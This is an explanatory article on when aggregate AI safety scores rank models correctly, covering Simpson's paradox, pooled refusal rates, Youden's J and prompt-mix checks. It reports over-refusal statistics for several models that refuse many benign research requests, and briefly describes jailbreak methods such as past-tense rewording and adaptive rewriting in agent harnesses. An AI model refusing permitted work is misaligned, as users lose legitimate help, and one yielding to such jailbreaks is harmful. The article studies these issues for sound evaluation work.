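# When aggregate safety scores rank AI models correctly, and how to check

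## How averaging over prompts can change which model looks safer

An AI safety test measures how a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, behaves when people ask it for things it should not provide. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts and records its responses. Some prompts are harmful requests, such as asking for help with laundering money. Others only look harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, labels each response as refused, safe or harmful. The evaluator then calculates a rate from each model's labels and ranks the models by that rate.

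Evaluators often sort prompts into subgroups by category, such as fraud or self-harm, or by difficulty. For example, a plain request for a phishing email is easier for a model to recognise than the same request written as dialogue for a novel.

Four rates are enough for most comparisons. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it declines. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the model produces harmful content. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to elicit harmful behaviour that the judge counts as successful. On a set of harmful prompts, the refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate may not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a harmful prompt without producing harmful content.

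An aggregate score is one number for a model that combines its results over all prompts or all subgroups. It is usually a weighted average:

S = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

Here rₖ is the model's rate in subgroup k, and wₖ is the weight the evaluator gives that subgroup in the aggregate score. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

An evaluator who divides all correct responses by all prompts is weighting the subgroups, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a model is scored on n prompts, including nₖ from subgroup k, and answers xₖ of those nₖ correctly. Its overall rate is Σₖ xₖ / n, which equals Σₖ (nₖ/n)(xₖ/nₖ). Each subgroup's rate is therefore weighted by nₖ/n, the subgroup's share of the model's scored prompts. These shares are the model's prompt mix. If two models have different prompt mixes, their overall rates weight the subgroups differently.

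### A constructed reversal

In this hypothetical example, two models each receive 1,000 harmful prompts, some overt and some disguised. A model's score is the share of prompts it refuses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overt requests | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Disguised requests | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All requests | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

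Model A refuses a larger share of both the overt and the disguised requests, yet its aggregate score is 15 points lower. This is a strict reversal, in which one model does better in every subgroup but worse overall. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox.

The models differ in both their subgroup rates and their prompt mixes, and the effect of each can be calculated separately. If model B had A's mix of 20% overt and 80% disguised prompts but kept its own subgroup rates, it would score 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, which is 9 points behind A. With its own mix of 80% overt and 20% disguised, B scores 82%. That 24-point gain comes entirely from the mix, because B's rate on each kind of prompt is the same in both cases. Subtracting the 24 points from A's 9-point lead gives A's 15-point deficit in the table. If both models had B's mix, A would lead by 88% to 82%.

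Checking the totals would not have exposed the problem, because each model answered 1,000 prompts and the two together answered 1,000 overt and 1,000 disguised ones. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* has a hiring example with equal totals too. Thirteen men and thirteen women apply for jobs at a university, and its two departments, History and Geography, get thirteen applicants each. Women do better in History (2 of 8 women hired, against 1 of 5 men) and in Geography (4 of 5 women, against 6 of 8 men), yet the university hires seven men and six women. This happens because more of the women apply to History, which hires fewer people. Small samples are not the cause, since the reversal would remain if every figure were multiplied by a thousand.

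Real data can behave the same way. *Simpson's paradox … and how to avoid it* (Norton and Divine, 2015) retells a case from eight Dutch hospitals, where 3.3% of patients on preventive antibiotics developed a urinary tract infection, against 4.6% of the others. Yet patients on antibiotics had a higher infection rate both in the hospitals where infections were rare (1.8% against 0.7%) and in those where they were common (13.3% against 6.5%). Their overall rate was lower because about 87% of them came from low-infection hospitals, compared with 32% of the others.

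The subgroup rates alone are enough to tell whether a reversal is possible. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest components, so if A's worst subgroup rate is higher than B's best, A stays ahead whatever mix of prompts each model gets. In the constructed example, A's worst rate is 60% and B's best is 90%, so the ranges overlap. Whenever they overlap, some choice of subgroup sizes produces a reversal without changing the rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) credits this result to the statistician Yashaswini Mittal.

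It is harder to say how often reversals happen. The same entry cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which the chance of a reversal in a randomly generated table was no more than about 3%. This is only slightly reassuring, because the figure depends on the sampling assumptions and researchers can group real data along many dimensions. A safety test is also very different from a randomly generated table, because the people who assemble it decide how many easy and hard prompts to include.

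### When the aggregate order must match the subgroups

Suppose model A does at least as well as model B in every subgroup. A's aggregate score is then at least as high as B's whenever three conditions hold:

1. A higher number means safer in every subgroup.
2. Both models get the same weights.
3. The score never falls when a subgroup result improves.

For a weighted average the proof takes one line. Write aₖ and bₖ for the two models' rates in subgroup k. With the same weights for both,

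S(A) − S(B) = Σₖ wₖ (aₖ − bₖ).

No weight or difference is negative, so the sum cannot be negative. If A is strictly better in at least one subgroup with a positive weight, A is strictly better overall.

The argument also covers scores that are not averages, such as a model's worst subgroup rate, as long as the evaluator uses the same formula for both models. If we replace B's results with A's one subgroup at a time, each replacement leaves that subgroup's result the same or improves it, so by condition 3 no replacement lowers the score. After the last replacement the results are A's, so A's score is at least as high as B's.

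Pearl's *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016) states the causal version, that an action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subpopulation must raise it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change how the population divides into subpopulations. His derivation also requires the subpopulations to have the same weights with and without the action.

Conditions 1 and 2 can fail in ordinary practice. A refusal rate that pools harmful and harmless prompts breaks condition 1, since refusing a harmless request makes nobody safer. The models in the constructed example break condition 2. A weighted average meets condition 3 because no weight is negative, but other formulas may not. For example, an evaluator might penalize uneven behaviour by scoring each model as its average subgroup rate minus the gap between its best and worst subgroups. Suppose one model refuses 60%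 of harmful requests in both of two subgroups, and another refuses 90% in one and 60% in the other. The first scores 60 and the second scores 75 − 30 = 45, even though the second model's refusal rate is at least as high in both subgroups.

A further assumption is that the score depends only on the subgroup results. An overall rate meets this assumption only if each prompt belongs to exactly one subgroup. Many prompts could reasonably carry two labels, and then the ranking can reverse even when both models get identical prompts. In another constructed case, there are 700 harmful prompts, of which 200 concern only fraud, 200 concern only hacking and 300 concern both. Model A refuses only the 300 mixed prompts, and model B refuses only the other 400. A's refusal rate is 300 of 500, or 60%, in both fraud and hacking, while B's is 40% in each. Overall, though, A refuses 43% and B refuses 57%.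 Pearl notes that Aumann, Hart and Perry showed more generally that the sure-thing principle is valid only when the subpopulations form a partition, meaning they cover every case without overlapping.

The three conditions protect the order of two models, but whether they also protect the size of the gap depends on how the evaluator expresses it. If the gap is a difference in percentage points, the aggregate gap is a weighted average of the subgroup gaps, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. An aggregate odds ratio can fall outside the subgroup range. This measure, common in medical statistics, divides one model's odds of success by the other's. Suppose model A refuses 90% of overt and 50% of disguised requests, while model B refuses 50% and 10% (these figures are also constructed). The odds ratio is 9 in both subgroups. If the subgroups are weighted equally, the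 average refusal rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, and the odds ratio is about 5.4, so A still leads, but by less on this measure than in either subgroup.

The argument so far assumes that one model does at least as well as the other in every subgroup. Often there is instead a crossing, where one model does better in some subgroups and the other does better in the rest. The subgroups then have no shared ranking for the aggregate to preserve, so the choice of weights determines which model ranks first. The best-known example of Simpson's paradox partly involves a crossing. In 1975 Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted, and found that the disadvantage to women disappeared when they compared applicants within departments. Norton and Divine point out that men had the higher admission rate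 in a substantial number of departments and women did in a substantial number of others, so the overall gap was not reversed in every department.

### Yule, Simpson and Blyth

Karl Pearson and colleagues described a related effect in 1899, but the British statistician Udny Yule gave the early account most relevant to comparing groups. In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903), Yule warned about "the mixing of distinct records". He imagined a trait that half of all fathers and sons have and a tenth of all mothers and daughters have, with no inheritance in either line. If the two records are pooled equally, 43% of the children of parents with the trait have it too, compared with 30% of all children. Pooling alone makes the trait look inherited, because most parents with the trait are fathers, and the record pairs them with sons, who have the trait more often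 than daughters do.

Yule's formula for this illusory association multiplies how strongly the grouping variable (here sex) is associated with the first attribute by how strongly it is associated with the second, so the illusion disappears if either is zero. He applied this to a trial of an antitoxin. If women die of the disease more often than men and doctors give the antitoxin mostly to men, the antitoxin will seem to work even if it does nothing. He recommended treating the same proportion of patients of each sex, which gives the sexes the same weights in the treated and untreated groups.

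Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, already called the hazards of combining contingency tables "well known". In his medical example, combining the tables makes an association disappear rather than reverse. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients and 4 of 7 untreated patients survive. Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients and 2 of 5 untreated patients survive. The treated do better in both groups, but when the two groups are combined, exactly half of the treated and half of the untreated survive. Simpson thought one could hardly reject the treatment as worthless when it helped both men and women.

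His more original point was that the figures alone are not enough to decide whether to trust the subgroups or the total. He showed this by using the same numbers in another example, a pack of 52 playing cards that a baby has been handling, with "dirty" and "clean" in place of male and female. Red cards are plain (not court cards) more often than black ones, both among the dirty cards and among the clean. But colour and rank are unrelated in a full pack, so here the combined table gives the sensible answer.

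Comparing results within subgroups can mislead when the treatment affects which subgroup a patient falls into. Norton and Divine give an invented trial in which 86% of patients on treatment A survive septic shock, compared with 70% on treatment B. The two treatments do equally well among patients with low blood pressure, and equally well among the rest. But the doctors measured blood pressure after a day of treatment, by which time it had crashed in far more of the patients on B. Splitting patients by blood pressure therefore hides A's benefit, which was to prevent more of those crashes. A safety evaluator would run the same risk by sorting test conversations according to something the model had influenced, such as their length.

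In 1972, two decades after Simpson's paper, the mathematician Colin Blyth named the effect Simpson's paradox, defined it as a reversal, and worked out how extreme it can get. His limits, which the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reproduces, allow very large reversals. In a constructed example, model A refuses all overt requests and 2% of disguised ones, while model B refuses each type at half the rate, 50% and 1%. If 99% of A's prompts are disguised and 99% of B's are overt, A refuses about 3% overall and B about 50%.

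Blyth also used the paradox to argue against a rule of rational choice, the economist and statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would prefer an option whether or not an event happened should prefer it without knowing if the event will happen. Blyth's counterexample was a betting game, which can be played with the first constructed test above. A gambler chooses a model, draws one of its 1,000 responses at random, and wins a dollar if it is a correct refusal. She should pick model A if she is told that the prompt will be overt, and also if she is told that it will be disguised. But if she is told nothing, she should pick model B, because she will win 82% of the time with B and 67% with A.

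Pearl accepts that the game is a counterexample to Savage's wording. He attributes the problem to the draw, because choosing B's records instead of A's raises the chance of drawing an overt prompt from 20% to 80%. His corrected principle excludes choices that change this chance. A company deciding which of the two models to offer the public is usually not in the gambler's position. If its users would send the same requests to either model, A will refuse more of the harmful ones.

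## Decide what a safer score means before ranking

In the first constructed test, the aggregate order was wrong because the two models received different prompt mixes. A pooled refusal rate can give the wrong order even when both models receive the same prompts. It counts refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, so it also rises when a model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt.

Suppose two models each receive the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts (another constructed case).

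| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 5 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Pooled refusal rate | 47.5% | 70% |
| Correct responses | 185 of 200 (92.5%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Model A does better than Model B on both harmful and harmless prompts. It refuses 10 more of the harmful ones and 55 fewer of the harmless ones. B looks safer by 22.5 points only because it refuses more harmless prompts.

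Adding harmful prompts to the test would put A ahead of B only if they made up more than about 85% of all prompts, assuming each model kept its two refusal rates. At 80%, B would still lead by 76% to 73%.

Scoring correct responses, as in the last row, fixes the problem here. Another option is Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine:

J = (refusal rate on harmful prompts) − (refusal rate on harmless prompts)

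A model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one has a J of 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a J of 0, and one that refuses harmless prompts more often than harmful ones has a negative J. In the example, J is 0.85 for A and 0.20 for B. Because J uses a separate rate for each kind of prompt, it does not depend on how many of each the test contains. When the test contains equal numbers of both, the share of correct responses is (1 + J)/2, so the two measures rank models the same way.

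### Refusal rates and Youden's J on real models

*RefusalBench* tests how language models respond to research requests in protein design. Its May 2026 snapshot covers 19 models and 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. The prompts in a triple set the same task but name different biological targets, one for each of three risk tiers: benign, borderline and dual-use. The benign prompts involve ordinary human proteins. The dual-use prompts involve targets that carry a regulatory flag or require high-containment laboratories. Dual-use work can serve medicine but could also help someone cause harm.

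The matching matters because the type of task affects refusals. Among the benign prompts, Anthropic's models refused 84% of requests about designing enzymes but only 10% of requests about predicting protein structures. If one tier had more enzyme tasks than another, a difference in refusals between them could come from the task rather than the risk.

Each model received each prompt five times. Six calls failed, leaving 13,389 labelled responses. AI judges sorted the responses into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (answering a narrower or altered version of the task), direct refusal and non-responsive output. The researchers also ran 15 separate control prompts five times each. Any well-aligned model should refuse these prompts, which ask for practical help in making something more harmful and have no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose.

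The table gives results for the 13 models with the highest overall refusal rates, from highest to lowest. The overall rate pools the three tiers and leaves out the control set. Both versions of J subtract the benign refusal rate, one from the dual-use rate and one from the control rate. The numbers in brackets are ranks among all 19 models.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign | Dual-use | Control set | J, dual-use | J, control |
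|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 (13) | 0.09 (15) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 (7) | 0.23 (12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 (4) | 0.67 (7) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 (3) | 0.67 (6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.68 (2) | 0.68 (5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 (6) | 0.42 (11) |
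| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 (1) | 0.97 (1) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 (5) | 0.06 (16) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 14.0% | 72.0% | 0.08 (10) | 0.66 (8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 (8) | 0.92 (2) |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% | 0.06 (11=) | 0.45 (9) |
| GLM-5 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% | 0.09 (9) | 0.73 (4) |
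| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% | 0.06 (11=) | 0.89 (3) |

The other six models (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, Amazon Nova Pro, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B) refused at most 1.1% of the prompts overall.

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but ranks 13th on the dual-use version of J, because it refuses benign and dual-use requests almost equally often. Grok 4.20 moves from seventh by refusal rate to first on J. As in the constructed example, Kimi refuses more prompts overall than Claude Opus 4.7, which has the second-highest refusal rate, but Opus 4.7 refuses more dual-use prompts and fewer benign ones.

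The pooled rate is just as misleading for comparing successive versions of one model. The overall refusal rate rose from 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91% for Opus 4.7, but both versions refused every dual-use prompt and every control prompt. Based on the majority of five trials, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were benign. These figures describe the models as Anthropic's API delivers them, possibly with filters outside the model, so they do not show whether the model itself became more cautious.

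### What the benchmark counts as a refusal

The paper behind the benchmark defines its refusal metric in three ways. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive outputs. The results section, like the table above, counts direct and indirect refusals, and a supplement counts all three types. The choice barely changes the overall refusal rate across models (30.4%, 30.2% and 31.5%, respectively), but it can change the order of individual models. On dual-use prompts, MiniMax M2.7 refuses more than Gemini 3.1 Pro under the methods definition (16.1% against 9.0%) but less under the results definition (14.0% against 17.0%).

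None of these definitions includes partial compliance, where a model does some of the task but leaves out important parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro partially complied with 64% of dual-use prompts and fully complied with 16%. Grok 4.20 also fully complied with 16% but refused most of the rest. Gemini could therefore have been about as safe as Grok here or much less safe, depending on what its partial answers contained. The study did not analyse the content of these answers, which the paper notes could range from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards harmless information.

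The paper also reports that counting partial compliance as refusal barely changes the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.997. That is hard to reconcile with its breakdown of dual-use responses, which gives a correlation of about 0.9. DeepSeek R1, which never refuses a dual-use prompt but partially complies with 36% of them, rises from last place to 11th.

Youden's J has a similar problem. The paper's main analyses use the dual-use version, but the public results page for *RefusalBench* uses the control version and labels it "the paper's headline metric". Grok ranks first on both, but many other models move. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth to second, while GPT-5.4 Mini falls from fifth to 16th because it refuses 42% of dual-use prompts but only 11% of the more blatant control prompts. The labelling may partly explain this odd result, because a phrase-matching program, rather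 than the AI judges, scored the control set. The results page also ranks three newer models, but their ranks are less certain because two of the three judges who assessed their responses were new.

### Is refusal the right answer to a dual-use request?

The dual-use version of J counts every refusal in that tier as correct, which is a strong assumption. The benchmark places prompts in the tier because of their biological target, and unlike the control prompts, they keep a legitimate research context. Someone developing a vaccine against a dangerous pathogen could reasonably send such a request. The paper acknowledges that it cannot tell whether refusals in the borderline and dual-use tiers were justified without having independent experts review the prompts.

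Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the clearest example of how much this matters. They refuse similar shares of benign prompts (3.0% and 3.8%) and nearly all the control prompts (100% and 96%), but Grok refuses 82% of dual-use prompts and Gemini 17%. An evaluator will therefore put Grok far ahead if they think a model should refuse dual-use requests, and prefer Gemini if they think it should answer them.

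Under the second view, dual-use refusals count as mistakes. A rough J for each model in the table is then its published refusal rate on the control set minus the average of its published benign and dual-use refusal rates. Nemotron 3 Super and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for first at 0.86, followed by GLM-5 at 0.69 and MiniMax M2.7 at 0.62. Grok drops to fifth at 0.58, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 0.68 to 0.34.

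Probably only some dual-use requests deserve refusal, but no statistical method can determine which ones from refusal rates alone. An evaluator has to decide what a good response would be, preferably for each prompt and before seeing the results. If experts disagree about a prompt, the evaluator can calculate the ranking both ways and see whether it changes.

### Measuring harm as well as refusals

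Even when a prompt is plainly harmful, refusal is not the only safe response. A model asked to justify a racist claim can answer by explaining why the claim is false. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, allowed for this by giving each response one of three labels:

- Refusal: the model declines or evades the request.
- Safe compliance: the model responds helpfully without harm, which can include correcting a harmful premise.
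- Unsafe compliance: the model produces, agrees with or assists in something harmful.

From these labels they calculated each model's over-refusal rate and harmful compliance rate. Safe compliance counts against a model on neither measure.

The audit covered open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four existing prompt sets. The text gives the number of models as 21, but the results table lists 22. On OR-Bench, one of the four sets, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% of benign prompts but complied unsafely with 29.7% of toxic ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of benign prompts and complied unsafely with 0.3% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures (40.7% and 11.7%), while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.8% and 0.2%).

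A pooled refusal rate would be especially uninformative on OR-Bench. Over 99% of its prompts are benign (80,359, compared with 655 toxic ones), so the rate would mostly measure over-refusal. Even if Airavata refused none of the toxic prompts, it would have by far the highest refusal rate of any model in the audit.

Al Hasan and Biswas's main result was that over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032), which they interpret as showing that the two are effectively independent. The table supports a weaker conclusion. On OR-Bench the correlation is about −0.02 with Airavata included and about −0.38 without it, so there may be a moderate trade-off among the other models, though the estimate is uncertain with so few of them. The examples are better evidence than the correlation because they show that a model can do well on both measures or badly on both.

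Two other claims in the audit need care. The first is that models generally protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata fits this pattern, since its highest harmful compliance rate (9.0%) is on prompts about mental disability. But DeepSeek-R1-7B has its lowest rate there, and most of the other models show no clear gap. The second claim is that behaviour stays stable within model families. The evidence for this covers only a few generations of two families, and the statistical test was not significant.

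BOLD, another of the four sets, contains no toxic prompts, so it has no harmful compliance rate, yet the table lists 0.00% for every model. Averaging the four sets would therefore give every model a perfect score for BOLD, even though BOLD did not measure harmful compliance.

Harm is hard to measure directly because judges must decide what counts as harm, and the audit's two AI judges agreed much less about harmful compliance than about over-refusal. A model may also have a low rate of harm either because it declines or because it tries to help and fails.

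*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) shows how much refusal rates and harm rates can diverge. It reports tests of four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests. Each model ran alone and inside five agent harnesses, the software that gives a model instructions and tools for scientific work. A keyword detector counted explicit refusals, and AI judges decided whether each attempt had produced a harmful response.

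Sometimes the same system was safer on both measures. Under an attack that kept rewriting each request based on the model's earlier answers, GPT-5.5 on its own refused 80% of the time, and the attack success rate was 2%. In the ChemToolAgent harness, its refusal rate fell to 6% and the attack success rate rose to 60%.

In other tests, the two measures disagreed. When the researchers put the requests in the past tense, adding the CACTUS harness to GPT-5.2 lowered the refusal rate from 81% to 52%, but it also lowered the average attack success rate from 8.0% to 0.7%. The model alone therefore looks safer by refusal rate but less safe by attack success rate. With direct requests, GPT-6-Luna refused 46% of the time alone and 9% in the DrugAgent harness, while its attack success rate was 2.7% alone and 1.3% in the harness. Those success rates represent 4 and 2 successes in 150 attempts each, a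 difference too small to rank the two systems. But the results do show that a 37-point drop in refusals need not bring a similar rise in harmful answers.

A response can be incomplete or technically wrong without being a refusal. Lee and colleagues warn that such errors are unlikely to remain a protection as models improve. This is a good reason to keep reporting refusals on harmful prompts alongside attack success. A system that rarely refuses these prompts but also rarely gives useful help may become dangerous when a more capable model replaces the current one.

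The definition of success also needs to state how many attempts an attacker gets. With past-tense requests to GPT-5.6-Luna, the average attack success rate was 26.7% for the model alone and 22.7% in the STELLA harness, which makes STELLA look safer. But if a request counts as successful when any of three attempts works, the rates are 36% and 40%, and the order reverses. The average describes a typical attempt, while the any-of-three rate is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

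### Two rates, a combined cost or a minimum

Once the evaluator has decided what counts as an error, there are three reasonable ways to compare models that make different errors.

The most cautious option is to report the rate of unsafe compliance with harmful prompts and the rate of refusal of harmless prompts separately. This requires no judgement about which error is worse, and it can still rule out many models. For 20 of the 22 models in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, either Qwen-2.5-32B or Mistral-7B does at least as well on both OR-Bench rates and better on at least one. The choice between those two is also easy for most purposes. Qwen refused 0.17% of harmless prompts and Mistral 0.04%, but Qwen complied unsafely with none of the harmful prompts and Mistral with 13.8%.

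Two rates do not always determine which model ranks higher, however. If refusal is the right response to dual-use prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is better on them than Grok 4.20 (100% refused against 82%) but worse on benign prompts (32% wrongly refused against 3%). Someone choosing between them must decide how much each kind of error matters.

According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, frequent refusal is the safer policy but can get in the way of clinicians, students and researchers, while rare refusal relies on users' good faith and may give dangerous knowledge to anyone who asks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who wrote in May 2026 that when using frontier AI for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration".

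An evaluator can state these costs explicitly and combine them:

expected cost per request = p × m × (1 − T) + (1 − p) × r × F

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, m is the loss from failing to refuse a harmful request, and r is the loss from refusing a harmless one. T and F are the model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. If the evaluator has measured the rate of harmful compliance, that rate can replace 1 − T, and m is then the loss from a harmful answer.

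The formula also shows that ranking by Youden's J is the same as ranking by expected loss when p × m equals (1 − p) × r. If one request in a thousand is harmful, ranking by J therefore assumes that failing to refuse a harmful request is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That ratio might be reasonable for some harms, but few people who report J would think to defend it.

Grok 4.20 fails to refuse 18.3% of dual-use prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses them all but wrongly refuses 29.3 percentage points more of the benign prompts. Grok therefore does less expected harm as long as p × m is less than about 1.6 times (1 − p) × r. If one request in a thousand is harmful, Sonnet becomes the better choice once a missed refusal is about 1,600 times as bad as a wrong one. People who disagree about the exact ratio can often still agree on whether it is well above or well below 1,600.

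A combined score hides which errors a model makes. On the control version of J, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.7 score almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.66. But Opus refuses every control prompt and a third of the benign ones, while MiniMax fails to refuse 28% of the control prompts and refuses 6% of the benign ones. A hospital and a biosecurity agency might reasonably choose differently between them, so an evaluator who combines the rates should still publish both.

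The remaining option is to set a minimum for one rate and rank the models that meet it by the other. This makes sense when a harm is so serious that no convenience should compensate for it. The *RefusalBench* paper expects a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of its control prompts. Eight of the 19 models met this standard, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest benign refusal rate among them, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the evaluator applied the same minimum to dual-use prompts instead, Grok and Gemini would fail and Sonnet would come first.

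The drawback of a minimum is that a small difference near it can decide whether a model passes. Gemini 3.1 Pro passes the control test with 72 refusals in 75 trials, and Nemotron 3 Super fails with 67, although Nemotron refuses fewer benign prompts. Evaluators should choose the minimum before they see the results, for a reason they can state, and use enough prompts to tell whether a model really meets it.

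## Check that the models were scored on the same prompts

If one model does better in every subgroup but worse overall, the two models must have been scored on different mixes of prompts. This holds as long as each prompt belongs to exactly one subgroup and a higher rate is either better in every subgroup or worse in every subgroup. With the same mix, each subgroup would have the same weight in both models' overall rates, so the model that did better in every subgroup would also do better overall.

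The basic check is to count each model's scored prompts in every subgroup. If each subgroup makes up the same share of both models' prompts, a strict reversal is impossible, but the comparison may still be unfair because one model's fraud prompts may be harder than the other's. Item-level results, which record each model's labelled response to every prompt, are better evidence because they show whether the prompts were identical.

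### How the prompts come to differ

Two models can be scored on the same named benchmark but on different prompts, for example because the benchmark changed between versions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the industry consortium MLCommons developed its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Version 0.5 introduced a comparison of plain and attacked prompts, version 0.7 developed a new way to classify and select attacks, and version 1.0 was the first complete run of the method. Comparing one model's score on 0.5 with another's on 1.0 would mix differences between the tests with differences between the models. Outsiders would struggle to check how far the prompts overlap, because MLCommons withholds the exact attack prompts to limit misuse.

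Version 1.0 is balanced. It starts from 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards and applies the same attacks to all eight models. The researchers built twelve attacks but left one out of the analysis for every model because of a problem with the evaluator. The score therefore covers less, but the models are still scored on the same mix of prompts.

Changing the scored items matters most when models have similar scores. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examines pairs of models from different families that score within one percentage point of each other. On four of five benchmarks, these pairs switched order more often than a comparable random change of items would explain, although the overall rankings stayed stable.

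Failed calls can also remove prompts. *RefusalBench* had six failed calls, but each model had 705 calls, so even if all six belonged to one model, its refusal rate would change by less than a percentage point. Filtering can remove prompts too. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) planned 468 safety prompts for each version of each model, but notes that the number of judged responses varies after filtering.

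Evaluators can instead keep blocked runs in the count, but then they have to decide how to score them. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents, which are language models equipped with software for carrying out tasks. In one of the six risk domains, the provider's safety filter stopped some of one agent's runs, and the benchmark scored these as runs with no observed attack. This keeps the number of cases equal across agents, but it measures the product, including its filter, rather than the model alone.

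Some attacks adapt to the target model. Under the rewriting attack used by Lee and colleagues, models that started with the same requests could end up facing different prompts. The evaluator can still compare the models by starting request if the attacking program and the number of attempts are the same. The evaluator should also form subgroups from the starting requests, because the models' answers help shape the final prompts. Even with identical prompts, a judge that errs more often on one model's responses can distort the comparison, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains.

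Comparisons based on live traffic offer the least control over which prompts each model receives. A coding assistant and a companion app attract different users, so one may produce fewer harmful answers because fewer of its users request them. An evaluator with access to the logs could send the same recorded prompts to both models. This works best for opening messages, because later messages respond to what the original model said.

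Tests of agents sometimes count only runs that reached a certain point or completed the task, so each agent is scored on a different set of tasks.

### Split the gap into behaviour and prompt mix

In the first constructed test, model A refused more of both the overt and the disguised requests than model B did, but scored 67% overall, against model B's 82%. Kitagawa's decomposition splits this gap of −15 points into a part due to the models' behaviour and a part due to their prompt mixes.

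Write aₖ and bₖ for the two models' refusal rates in subgroup k, and pₖ and qₖ for the shares of A's and B's prompts in that subgroup. Then

S(A) − S(B) = Σₖ ½(pₖ + qₖ)(aₖ − bₖ) + Σₖ ½(aₖ + bₖ)(pₖ − qₖ).

The first sum, the behaviour part, multiplies each subgroup's difference in refusal rates by its share of the prompts, averaged over the two models. The second sum, the mix part, multiplies each subgroup's difference in shares by its refusal rate, averaged the same way. The two parts add up exactly to the original gap, because multiplying out the brackets cancels the terms pₖbₖ and qₖaₖ and leaves Σₖ pₖaₖ − Σₖ qₖbₖ.

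For overt requests, A's share is 20% and B's is 80%, an average of 50%. For disguised requests the shares are the other way round, so the average is again 50%. The calculation is then:

- Behaviour: 0.5 × (95 − 90) + 0.5 × (60 − 50) = 2.5 + 5 = +7.5 points
- Mix: 92.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 55 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −55.5 + 33 = −22.5 points

A's better behaviour adds 7.5 points and its harder prompts take away 22.5, which gives the gap of −15.

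Kitagawa's figure of 7.5 points is the average of A's lead under its own mix (9 points) and its lead under B's mix (6 points), so neither mix serves as the standard.

The two terms in the mix calculation are meaningful only as a sum, because subtracting the same number from both average refusal rates would change each term but not their total. It would therefore be wrong to say that overt requests lowered A's score by 55.5 points. The behaviour part also needs some caution, because if A's disguised requests were harder than B's, it would include that difference in difficulty.

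### Repair an unequal comparison

The most direct fix is to recompute the rates using only the prompts for which every model has a result. This also removes differences in difficulty that the category labels miss. But it requires results for individual prompts, and it leaves little to analyse if the models share few of them. It can also bias the test if the models or their filters influence which prompts remain. For example, if a provider's filter blocks the most dangerous requests and the evaluator drops them for every model, the ranking will reflect only how the models handle milder requests.

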